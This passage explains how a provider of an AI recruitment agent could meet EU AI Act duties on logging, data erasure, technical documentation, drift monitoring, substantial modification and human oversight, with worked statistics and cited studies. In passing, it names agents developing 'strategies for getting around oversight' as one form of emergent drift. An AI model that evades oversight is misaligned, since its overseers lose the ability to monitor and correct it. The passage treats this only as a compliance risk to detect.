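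A firm can also divide access into tiers. Engineers might see only timings and error codes, while recruiters see their own cases. A small investigation team could see the full content, and the system would record each time they open it. Someone has to define the roles, approve exceptions and withdraw access when staff change jobs. This approach preserves all the evidence, though investigations may take longer. It does not satisfy an erasure request, because the firm still stores as much personal data as before.

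Retention by field gives each kind of data its own deletion date. The hospital could delete the CV text when the time limit for claims passes, and keep model versions, tool names and error codes for years. Engineers must label every field and ensure that deletion covers backups and processors' copies. Once the CV text is deleted, the log can still show how often licence checks fail, but not why a particular nurse was rejected.

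For hiring, the last three methods work well together, with redaction used only for details the decision never needs, such as photographs or bank details. If setting this up took an engineer 40 days at €600 a day (both assumptions), it would cost €24,000, over a thousand times the yearly storage and monitoring bill for the recruitment agent's logs.

Deletion also conflicts with the chained hashes that reveal tampering, because removing a name from an entry changes its hash. The provider can avoid this by hashing the personal data separately, together with a random value:

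c(k) = H(personal data k, random value k)

h(k) = H(other fields k, c(k), h(k−1))

To erase personal data, the provider deletes it and the random value but keeps c(k), so the chain still verifies. If c(k) were computed without the random value, a laptop could recover a seven-digit licence number in seconds by trying all ten million possibilities. The chain still shows that nobody has altered the other fields, but it can't reveal what the deleted text contained.

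### When a court orders a company to keep its logs

A court can override even a careful deletion schedule, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The New York Times and other news publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence that people used the chatbot to read articles without paying. They argued that these users were especially likely to delete their chats.

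In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

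The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers of the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement as exempt. Under those agreements OpenAI stores no prompts or answers, so it had nothing to preserve. CVs processed by a recruitment agent on the ordinary API could have stayed in storage for months because of a lawsuit unrelated to the applicants or the employer. Following the Spanish advice on "no log" components would have prevented that.

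In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that it already held tens of billions of chats that the publishers could sample, and that they had no evidence that deleted chats were different. It also argued that complying with the order would break its privacy promises and, if the order were read literally, take months of engineering time. The public copy redacts the exact time and cost. OpenAI had an interest in making the burden look heavy, and it reports in the same document that it had already begun preserving text from ChatGPT and the API. The court had since limited the order to what OpenAI had managed to do. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

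In October 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved a settlement of the dispute over preservation, which ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of 26 September, after 136 days. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever the users were. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, attribute the exception for those regions to privacy compliance. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify by itself.

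Redaction can damage evidence, as a related dispute over 20 million older chats illustrates. OpenAI used software to remove personal details from the chats before handing them over. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that Wang found the redactions excessive in January 2026 and told the company to redo them and remove less. The publishers asked for sanctions in July. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the redactions made the logs "unusable" and that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of other chats. OpenAI had denied in 2025 that it deleted data in response to the lawsuit.

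Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product before a court asks for them. The labels required for retention by field would provide much of what companies need to build these controls. If the rejected nurse sued, the hospital could suspend deletion for that vacancy and let the other applicants' data expire on time.

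## Writing the technical documentation at one company

Once engineers have set up logging, software produces the logs automatically. The technical documentation takes more human work because it has to explain design choices, tests and risks to a regulator who has never seen the system. Few companies let outsiders watch them write it, but *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives an account from inside a startup, where Jarvers, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, was also the AI governance officer.

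### Fourteen requirements in 90 minutes

The startup makes AI software that supports training and work in industrial settings, and has about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products is high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare in case later ones were. The company already held certificates for information security (ISO 27001) and AI management (ISO 42001). These helped, but they cover a firm's procedures rather than each individual system, as the Act requires.

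Jarvers condensed the duties that concern developers into 14 requirements, including logging, risk management and instructions for use. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner discussed them in a 90-minute workshop, the most time management thought the company could spare. In three groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement, what the product needed and what they could do next. They then charted every proposal by impact and effort. The researchers and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, and the tasks went into the same project-management system as ordinary product work.

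The study follows three of these tasks over the next eight weeks.

| Task | Working time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install a logging tool | 32 hours | In use, and partly meets Article 12 |
| Draw architecture diagrams | 8 hours | Part of the technical documentation |
| Check that users know they are dealing with AI | 2 hours | Already the case; the company filed a note saying so |

The workshop took another 12 hours (eight people for an hour and a half), which brings the total to 54 hours. This excludes Jarvers's preparation time, which the study doesn't report.

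### Work the developers wanted and work they did not

The developers had wanted a logging tool anyway, because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. They chose Langfuse, an open-source program that records the inputs, outputs and cost of each call to a language model. Two of them installed it in two days. Everyone supported the logging requirement, but when a configuration problem held them up on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer deadline was close.

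The tool records which customer organisation used the system but not which person, so an employer could not use it to find out which recruiter overruled an agent.

The company already met some requirements. The chatbot's name, icon and opening message made clear that it was AI, and the security measures behind the ISO 27001 certificate covered much of the cybersecurity requirement. The team also counted human oversight as already met, because users review the output and the product takes no autonomous actions. The provider of an agent could not use that reasoning. Designing oversight for the recruitment agent, which emails candidates and edits records, would be a large task.

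The chart shows technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance as high effort and low impact. The developers rated the documentation's value beyond compliance as "negligible" and worried about keeping it current. They felt they already dealt with risks while debugging and reviewing code, and that a formal process would mainly serve auditors. They also found data governance unclear, because the company uses other firms' models and trains none of its own.

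These ratings measure what the developers would gain, but the documentation exists mainly so that outsiders can check the system. The ratings still suggest that quality may suffer, because people who see the documentation as box-ticking will probably fill it in that way. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. The evidence on attitudes is thin because it comes from eight people answering a colleague's survey. The data on hours is more informative, though it comes from a well-prepared company whose product is simpler than an agent.

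### What the team decided to write

The plan includes:

- architecture diagrams at three levels of detail, from the system's links with users and outside software down to the parts inside each main component;
- a diagram of how data flows through the system, and a catalogue of test data;
- a description of human oversight, with screenshots and workflow diagrams;
- descriptions of the existing tests, robustness measures and security measures;
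- updated instructions for use, a template for release notes and a plan for monitoring after sale.

Jarvers interviewed three developers and then drew the architecture diagrams with them. The diagrams cover most of one entry in Annex IV, which has 23 entries under nine headings.

The team also planned to use the simplified form that the Act promises to small firms, but the form did not yet exist. The July 2026 amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended simplified documentation to small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 11, a firm that wants to simplify its file must use the official form, which the Commission "shall establish". The Commission appears not to have published the form by early December. A startup that writes a full file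 now may have to rearrange it later, but waiting for the form leaves less time before December 2027.

### What Annex IV requires for an agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent's provider start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Annex IV has no entries called "tools" or "permissions", but a provider can hardly describe an agent's architecture, security and links with other software without listing the agent's tools and what each one allows it to do.

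The table applies this to the recruitment agent and separates what software can collect from what a person has to decide.

| Subject | Example of content | What software can collect | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Licence register, candidate database, calendar, email | The functions in the code, and how often the logs show each in use | Why the agent needs each tool, and whom it affects |
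| Permissions | May read the register, edit candidate records and send email | Access settings from each connected system | Whether each right is necessary, and which actions need a recruiter first |
| Model supplier | Company, model, version, and how the provider adapted it | The version that answered each call | Whether the model is suitable for hiring |
| Test results | Error rates overall and for groups of applicants | Scores, dates and test logs | Which groups, measures and limits to use, and who signs the report |
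| Known limits | Misreads some scanned licence numbers; untested in some languages | Failed conversions and unusual inputs | Which failures could cause harm, and what to tell the employer |

The permissions listed in the file should be taken from the settings that enforce them. Suppose an agent is instructed only to read candidates' salary records, but its account can also edit them. The file should list the right to edit, because a written instruction does not reliably constrain a language model. For this reason, Nannini and colleagues treat limiting an agent's access through controls outside the model as a compliance problem particular to agents.

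Information about the model is the hardest to obtain. The supplier of a general-purpose model must give the firms that build on it the items listed in Annex XII of the Act, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence (Future of Life Institute's copy). Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that only the authorities receive the fuller account of how and why the supplier trained the model as it did. The firm that builds the recruitment system must still show that the whole system complies.

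The firm can ask for more in its contract with the supplier. Article 25 requires a written agreement on the necessary information and technical access, but a small firm has little bargaining power, and the EU's AI Office has not published the voluntary model contract terms that the Act provides for. The firm can also test the model without access to its internals, for example by removing one detail from a CV and measuring how the score changes, or by submitting the same CV under names that suggest different origins. Such tests can reveal discrimination but do not explain its cause.

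Punzi and colleagues, who include staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for recruitment systems. One question is which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. If each took 15 minutes to answer, one person would need 122 hours, or about three weeks, to answer them all, not including any testing. The researchers have not yet evaluated the checklist with users. It is also written for a system that stops at a shortlist, so the provider of an agent that books interviews and emails candidates would probably need to add questions.

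### How much of the file software can write

A script can fill in the third column of the table each time the provider releases a new version. The script reads the tool definitions from the code, exports the access settings, and counts versions and errors in the logs. Comparing these sources can also reveal unused tools. If the agent has not used a tool in six months, the provider should probably remove it.

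A person has to make the decisions in the last column. If the script reports that 4% of CVs in one language fail to convert (an invented figure), someone has to choose between fixing the fault, warning the employer and excluding the language. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the documentation duty into five parts, and only one, evidence of performance, calls for testing the system. An assessor checks the other four by examining the provider's processes and records.

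Paul and Nandy (2026) automate more of the checking in *Governance-as-Code*. They wrote 43 criteria, and software tests each new build of a system against them and files the results under the relevant article of the Act. They tried this method on a high-risk advisory chatbot and a lower-risk content generator. The criteria replace phrases such as "appropriate levels" of accuracy with numbers that a program can check. But the numbers depend partly on the provider's own documented baseline, and a regulator could consider them too lenient.

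Other tools look for gaps in a provider's answers to a compliance questionnaire. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, describe the best measured of these tools in *ComplianceAtlas*. The tool applies fixed rules first and passes unclear answers to a language model. They tested it on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems. Two experts had identified 37 gaps in these items, such as missing accuracy thresholds or logs kept for less than six months.

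Precision is the share of reported gaps that are real, and recall is the share of real gaps that the tool reports. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tool found 32 of the 37 gaps and raised eight false alarms, giving it a precision of 0.800, a recall of 0.865 and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.831. The best alternative, OpenAI's GPT-4o with a few worked examples, found 24 gaps and raised 29 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.533. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might narrow the difference.

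The tool identified every case of logs kept too briefly, because that only requires comparing two numbers. It was much weaker at judging whether the people overseeing a system had enough information to oversee it, with an F1 score of 0.68. The test covered accuracy, robustness, logging and oversight, and none of the nine systems was labelled an agent. The tool reads only what the provider wrote in the questionnaire, so it can miss gaps the provider doesn't know about. Driouich and colleagues intend the tool to reduce expert review, not replace it.

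Language models can also draft the text, but this is risky when they lack the facts. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models judge compliance, gave a model an article of the Act, a short description of a system and a compliance profile. It asked the model to write technical documentation as if it were the provider, with consistent and realistic details. A provider that worked this way could end up with convincing documentation that doesn't match its actual system. Templates such as *TechOps* (2025) are safer because they supply the structure and leave the provider to fill in the facts.

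Someone still has to check the result. Few software developers or lawyers have the necessary mix of legal and technical knowledge, according to *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026). The paper's tool identifies which requirements apply to a particular system, but it needs the system's documentation as input.

### What the developers of 30 agents publish

Public information about agents falls far short of an Annex IV file. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, looking for 45 kinds of information on each. Eight of these concerned safety, testing and social impact, and for those eight it found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases.

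The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. A system card is a public report on tests and risks. Only four agents had one that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine agents had published capability scores. Agents for business workflows, the group closest to the recruitment agent, had the largest share of missing safety information, at 66%.

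These figures do not measure what companies have in their internal files. Staufer and colleagues used public sources, invited corrections from the developers and received substantive comments on only four agents. They acknowledge that they may have missed internal tests and risk management. An Annex IV file is for the authorities, not the public, and firms may keep parts of it secret to protect their designs or avoid helping attackers. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm test the security of its Breeze agents but did not publish the method or results. The diagrams and logs at the Munich researchers' startup are also internal, so outsiders would not see them either.

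The index also left out agents built for a single field, such as hiring, and the high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone, so its findings cannot show how many providers would fail an inspection. They matter more to a firm that builds a recruitment agent on one of these platforms, because the firm must obtain privately, or find out through its own tests, anything the platform's developer has not published about tests, permissions and limits.

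## Keeping the documentation accurate when the agent changes

Technical documentation describes an agent as it was when the provider assessed it. After release, the agent may gain tools, build up memories or run on a newer model, and the documentation can stop matching what the agent does. Nannini and colleagues therefore conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot at present meet the Act's requirements. Such drift is a change in behaviour that nobody planned or assessed and that the provider cannot detect.

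### The argument in steps

- Law: a high-risk system must meet the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness, and its provider must keep monitoring it after release.
- Interpretation of the law: to show that a changing agent still meets them, the provider must be able to tell whether its behaviour has left the limits that the conformity assessment covered.
- Engineering: for some agents the provider cannot tell, because nothing separates real drift from the ordinary variation between one run and the next.
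- Conclusion: nobody can lawfully put those agents on the EU market for high-risk uses.

Nannini and colleagues call this "the current legal position", but they wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk duties. For a new recruitment agent, the conclusion now applies from December 2027. Providers have until then to change their products so that the engineering premise is no longer true of them.

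### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. A planned change is therefore not a substantial modification, but the system must still comply afterwards.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* sets a lower threshold for a substantial modification, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it. A cautious provider would still treat a new language model as a possible substantial modification, because the model affects an agent's decisions more than the operating system does.

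A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider does this assessment itself, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 43*. The provider may not have to redo everything. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for parts that the change does not affect.

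CERRE works through a case close to the recruitment agent. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. That is probably a substantial modification, and it would make the retailer the provider. Other changes are harder to classify:

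- using the system for every job the company advertises;
- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift its performance for some groups;
- lowering the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's own settings page, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code.

### A new calendar, a growing memory and a replaced model

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in an agent: adaptation that the provider foresaw and tested, continued learning after release, and emergent drift. They treat the first as normal operation if the provider also documented it and assessed its risks. Examples are choosing a tool from a documented list, using information from earlier in the same session, and retrieving documents to answer a question.

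Suppose the employer switches to a different calendar product. If the provider planned for several calendars and tested them, the change is not substantial. Otherwise the change is unplanned, but a calendar that returns only free times is unlikely to affect compliance. A calendar that also exposes recruiters' private notes on candidates might affect it, because the notes could influence later scores. The provider has a much harder task if the agent can find and connect to new tools by itself, because the conformity assessment then covers a list of tools that the agent may no longer be using.

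Nannini and colleagues use "continued learning" to mean changing the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it every month on recruiters' decisions. They think such a change may count as a substantial modification unless the provider foresaw and tested it.

Memory built up over months can change an agent's behaviour even though the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. For example, the agent might store a note each time a recruiter overrules it. After six months it might have hundreds of notes and have begun to reject nurses with career breaks because two recruiters often did. Nannini and colleagues class persistent memory that shifts an agent's behaviour as emergent drift, along with strategies for getting around oversight and new ways of using tools.

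That classification is open to question. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) agree that memory changes only what a model is given to read, but add that it may count as adapting the AI *system*, and the high-risk rules apply to systems. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits the agent's memory fairly well. If a court agreed that memory is learning of this kind, a provider could plan for it in advance under the Act's rule on learning systems.

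When another company supplies the model and suddenly replaces it, the change does not fit neatly into any of these categories. If the provider requested the model by its general name, the agent may behave differently even though the provider has not changed it. In CERRE's example, the replacement significantly affects the system's accuracy, and the classification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update.

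Changes to other systems can have a similar effect. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set its alarms on the ward. A routine update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then work less well, because their maker tested them with the old ratings. The recruitment agent similarly depends on the software that converts CVs to text.

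### Snapshots, a baseline, thresholds and a procedure

Nannini and colleagues propose a minimum set of measures for making drift traceable. They do not specify intervals or numbers, so the details below are one way to apply the measures to the recruitment agent.

1. The provider saves a versioned snapshot of the agent's tools, memory and policies, meaning the rules on what it may do and when it needs a recruiter. A sensible provider would add the exact model version, the prompts and the settings. It could take a snapshot at every release and once a week in between. Memory snapshots contain personal data, so erasure requests apply to them too.
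2. During the conformity assessment, the provider records a behavioural baseline. This could include the share of applicants rejected, overall and by group, the share of licence checks that find no match, the number of tool calls per application and how often recruiters overrule the agent.
3. It decides in advance how far each measure may move before software raises an alarm.
4. A written procedure specifies who investigates an alarm, and how quickly. That person compares snapshots to find out what changed, then checks whether the assessment had planned for it and whether it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Meanwhile the provider can return the agent to the last good snapshot. The decision and the reasons go into the technical documentation.

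The snapshots must be complete enough to replay. If the nurse with a career break is rejected in June, the provider should be able to run the same application with January's memory and June's model, then with June's memory and January's model. Repeating each combination several times would show whether the memory or the model changed the result. Without this, according to Nannini and colleagues, drift and chance variation cannot be told apart.

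These measures belong in the provider's plan for monitoring the agent after release. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for recruitment systems.

### Telling drift from chance

Suppose the agent recommended rejection for 70% of applicants at the time of the assessment. (The figures in this example are invented, and the 70% is treated as exact.) The share will vary from month to month even if the agent stays the same. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. With 10,000 applications a month it is:

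SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.46 percentage points

A common choice is to raise an alarm when a month's result is more than three standard errors from the baseline, here about 1.4 points, so any month between 68.6% and 71.4% passes. A result of 72% is more than four standard errors away and would almost never happen by chance.

The alarm could also go off because the applicants have changed. For example, a vacancy advertised to students could attract more people without a licence. To check whether the agent has changed, the provider can run it every month on the same 1,000 test applications, ideally invented ones that contain nobody's personal data. Suppose 40 of them move from interview to rejection and 15 move the other way. By chance alone, roughly equal numbers would move in each direction. The imbalance is (40 − 15) / √(40 + 15), or about 3.4 standard errors, so the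 agent has probably changed.

Changes are harder to detect in small groups. If 200 applicants a month are over 55, the standard error for that group is 3.2 points and the alarm threshold is 9.7, so their rejection rate could rise from 70% to 78% without triggering the alarm. Over six months the group would number 1,200 and the threshold would fall to 4.0 points, low enough to catch the rise. By then, though, the agent would have recommended rejecting about 96 more of them than it would have at the old rate. Including more candidates over 55 in the test applications would reveal the change sooner.

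Lower thresholds catch drift earlier but produce more false alarms. A provider that checks 50 measures every month makes 600 checks a year. Chance alone would cause about two alarms a year with a threshold of three standard errors, and about 27 with a threshold of two. Staff who investigate 27 false alarms a year may stop taking alarms seriously.

The provider must compare each month with the original baseline. If it compares each month only with the month before, the rejection rate could rise by half a point every month without triggering an alarm and be six points higher after a year. CERRE raises the same concern about updates. It suggests that regulators consider a periodic check on whether many small changes have together become a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden.

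### What evaluation research can measure

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues ask when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. A provider could also use their measures to compare two versions of an agent's model.

One measure compares capability profiles, which are scores for broad abilities. It adds up the size of the change in each score:

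d = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + … + |change in ability n|

If successive updates move each ability in the same direction, their distances add up to the total distance from the original, so the measure is suitable for tracking a series of small updates.

The other measure compares the two versions' answers to the same questions and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

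κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ is 1 when two models agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose the old and new models each match an expert panel's yes-or-no decision on 90% of applications, but mostly make different mistakes and agree with each other on only 84%. Independent models would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The accuracy figure in the technical documentation would still be correct after the swap, but 1,600 of the 10,000 applicants each month would get a different recommendation.

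Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for general-purpose models, because these models have so many uses. In hiring, comparing individual answers seems more useful, since a new model can be as accurate as the old one and still treat a particular group worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold for either measure to policymakers, so a provider has to choose its own threshold and defend it.

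Research on agents is less developed. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath of systems in which several agents work together. The study proposes an "Agent Stability Index" and finds that the systems' behaviour degrades measurably but not at a steady rate, so a few good months are weak evidence about the next one. Nannini and colleagues also say that no published evaluation tools can yet demonstrate conformity for drift in such systems. A single recruitment agent with a known set of tools is a simpler case.

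### How much the argument rules out

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to agents whose drift cannot be traced, and providers have considerable control over whether it can. They can keep the tool list and model version fixed and have a person review memories before the agent uses them. These limits make the agent less adaptable, which some customers will dislike, but a hiring department may prefer a predictable agent.

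Nannini and colleagues support the engineering premise by pointing out that an agent using *k* tools over *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* different sequences. With six tools and 12 steps, that is about 2.2 billion, far too many to test. But most of these sequences would make no sense for a job application, and ordinary software can block them, for example by requiring a licence check before every score. The provider can then test a sample of the remaining sequences and monitor the agent in use.

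The interpretive premise is also weaker than it looks, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which is less than certainty about every change. Nannini and colleagues themselves write that before release a provider must address these engineering problems only to the degree the requirements demand, and need not have solved them. On that reading, a recruitment agent with good but imperfect monitoring could comply. The argument is much stronger against an agent that finds its own tools and keeps memories nobody reviews.

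Even with good monitoring, a provider may not be able to tell when an agent has been modified in the legal sense. Nannini and colleagues observe that EU product law treats a modification as an event, such as a software update, whereas an agent's memory changes a little with every application. There may be no particular day on which the agent became a different system. Regular snapshots give the provider fixed points to compare, but the law does not specify how much two snapshots must differ for the change to count as a modification.

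### Planning changes in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The exception covers changes to the system "and its performance", so a plan for such changes should include performance limits as well as a list of updates.

Replacing a model is not the same as the model learning, so this exception probably does not cover it. The provider can rely instead on the definition in Article 3(23), which excludes any change that the initial assessment foresaw or planned. Neither article specifies how detailed the plan must be. A sentence reserving the right to upgrade the model would probably not be enough, because an assessor cannot evaluate an unspecified upgrade.

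The United States has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance from the FDA, the drug and device regulator, on updating devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan should include the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has cleared or approved the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance also describes when a modification still needs a new application.

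This approach helps with a problem that Pacchiardi and colleagues raise. They know of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A change plan can work without such a prediction, because it commits the provider to a test and a limit, and an update that fails the test is not released under the plan. For the recruitment agent, the plan could look like this (the limits are invented):

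| Planned change | Test before release | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Different calendar product | 200 trial bookings | The agent can read free times and nothing else |
| Monthly addition to memory | The 1,000 test applications | A net shift of no more than 20 recommendations towards rejection or interview |
| New model version | The same applications, plus pairs of CVs that differ only in the name | The same limit, and no consistent difference between the names |

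The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. In Europe, the provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own plan. This is faster and cheaper, but a regulator may decide two years later that the plan was too vague and that several past updates were substantial modifications.

### Model updates and what a supplier must disclose

No one appears to have published a count of how often suppliers' model updates would trigger a reassessment. The number will depend heavily on which changes the provider's plan covers. Suppose the provider releases its own update every month and its supplier replaces the model twice a year. Without a plan, the provider has to examine 14 unplanned changes a year and pay for a reassessment whenever one proves substantial. With a plan that covers all 14, it reassesses only when it wants to release an update that has failed its test. A broad plan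 requires more testing before the first sale, so it partly moves the work earlier.

CERRE recommends keeping routine updates outside the substantial-modification rules so that firms aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series the paper belongs to, although the author is solely responsible for its conclusions. Exempting small fixes is reasonable, but a new model that changes 1,600 recommendations a month is hard to call routine, even if the model is replaced often.

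A forced change of model in 2028 could also end the exemption for a recruitment agent already on the market. The exemption lasts only while the agent has had no significant design changes, according to *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

To manage all this, the provider has to know when its model will change. The Act is largely silent on how companies along the supply chain should notify each other of modifications, according to CERRE. The Digital Omnibus helps a little. In the European Union's final text, the duty to make a written agreement on information and technical access now explicitly covers the supplier of an "AI model". Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The duty doesn't extend to a fixed period of notice, so a small provider should try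 to get these terms into the contract:

- access to a dated model version that the supplier will not alter;
- several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it;
- a period in which both versions are available, so that the provider can compare them;
- a description of what changed, including any known new weaknesses.

If the supplier refuses, the provider can still run its own tests on stored or invented applications before switching. Trying the new model on real applicants is riskier because, as CERRE notes, a regulator could treat the trial as deployment of a modified system. The provider can instead run a model with openly available weights on its own servers, where the model changes only when the provider changes it. It then has to pay for the servers and keep them secure.

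The operators of outside tools may have even fewer obligations to the provider. Nannini and colleagues point out that these operators fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, and that contracts with them cannot be agreed beforehand if the agent picks its tools while running. If the licence register changes its number format, the provider may learn of it only from a sudden rise in "no match found" entries in its own log.

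## How many people it takes to oversee an agent

A drift alarm is useful only if someone has time to investigate it. Storing and monitoring the recruitment agent's logs costs less than $20 a year, but recruiters' time is far more expensive. The time oversight takes depends on whether people approve the agent's actions beforehand, watch it run or check its work afterwards.

### The draft standard on human oversight

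CEN's draft European standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. Human oversight was originally part of the logging standard, and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still listed it there in February. The British edition of the separate draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July. The German edition followed on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October. CEN apparently had not published a final version by early December.

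In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC aimed to have its delayed AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. The logging standard is now due a year after its comment stage opened. At that pace, the oversight standard would appear around August 2027 and the EU could cite it in November, a few weeks before the high-risk duties begin. The German edition of the draft costs at least €105.20. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, calls for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

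BSI describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector. The contents list from CEN has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover:

- how quickly a person has to react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible;
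- overload of the people in charge, and conflicts between their tasks;
- measures that the deployer carries out, with limits on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after other safeguards;
- testing for automation bias;
- functions to disregard, override or reverse an output and to bring the system to a safe state.

No general heading covers approval before an action. Only the part on remote biometric identification has a heading on technically blocking unreviewed results. Approval could still fit under alert-triggered intervention if software alerts a recruiter when the agent reaches a risky step and the agent waits for an answer before continuing. A separate international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was also under development in July, according to Portail Qualité.

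### Before, during or after the action

With approval beforehand, the agent proposes an action and software holds it until a person allows or refuses it. Only this form of oversight can stop a particular mistake before it has any effect, but the agent has to wait.

With monitoring, the agent runs freely while a person watches it and can stop it. Trading firms monitor their algorithms this way. The recruitment agent finishes about one application a minute during working hours. If a fault makes it reject everyone and a recruiter takes ten minutes to notice, the fault affects about ten applicants. Monitoring is much weaker against a fault that changes one decision in 500, because nothing on the screen looks unusual.

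With review afterwards, a person checks finished cases and corrects any mistakes. This doesn't slow the agent down, and the reviewer can look for patterns across many cases. But the mistakes have already taken effect by then, and some can't be undone.

Article 14 requires measures proportionate to the risk and does not prescribe any of these for hiring. The provider can build the measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, says in its non-binding guide that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that systems with less human oversight need stricter checks and governance elsewhere.

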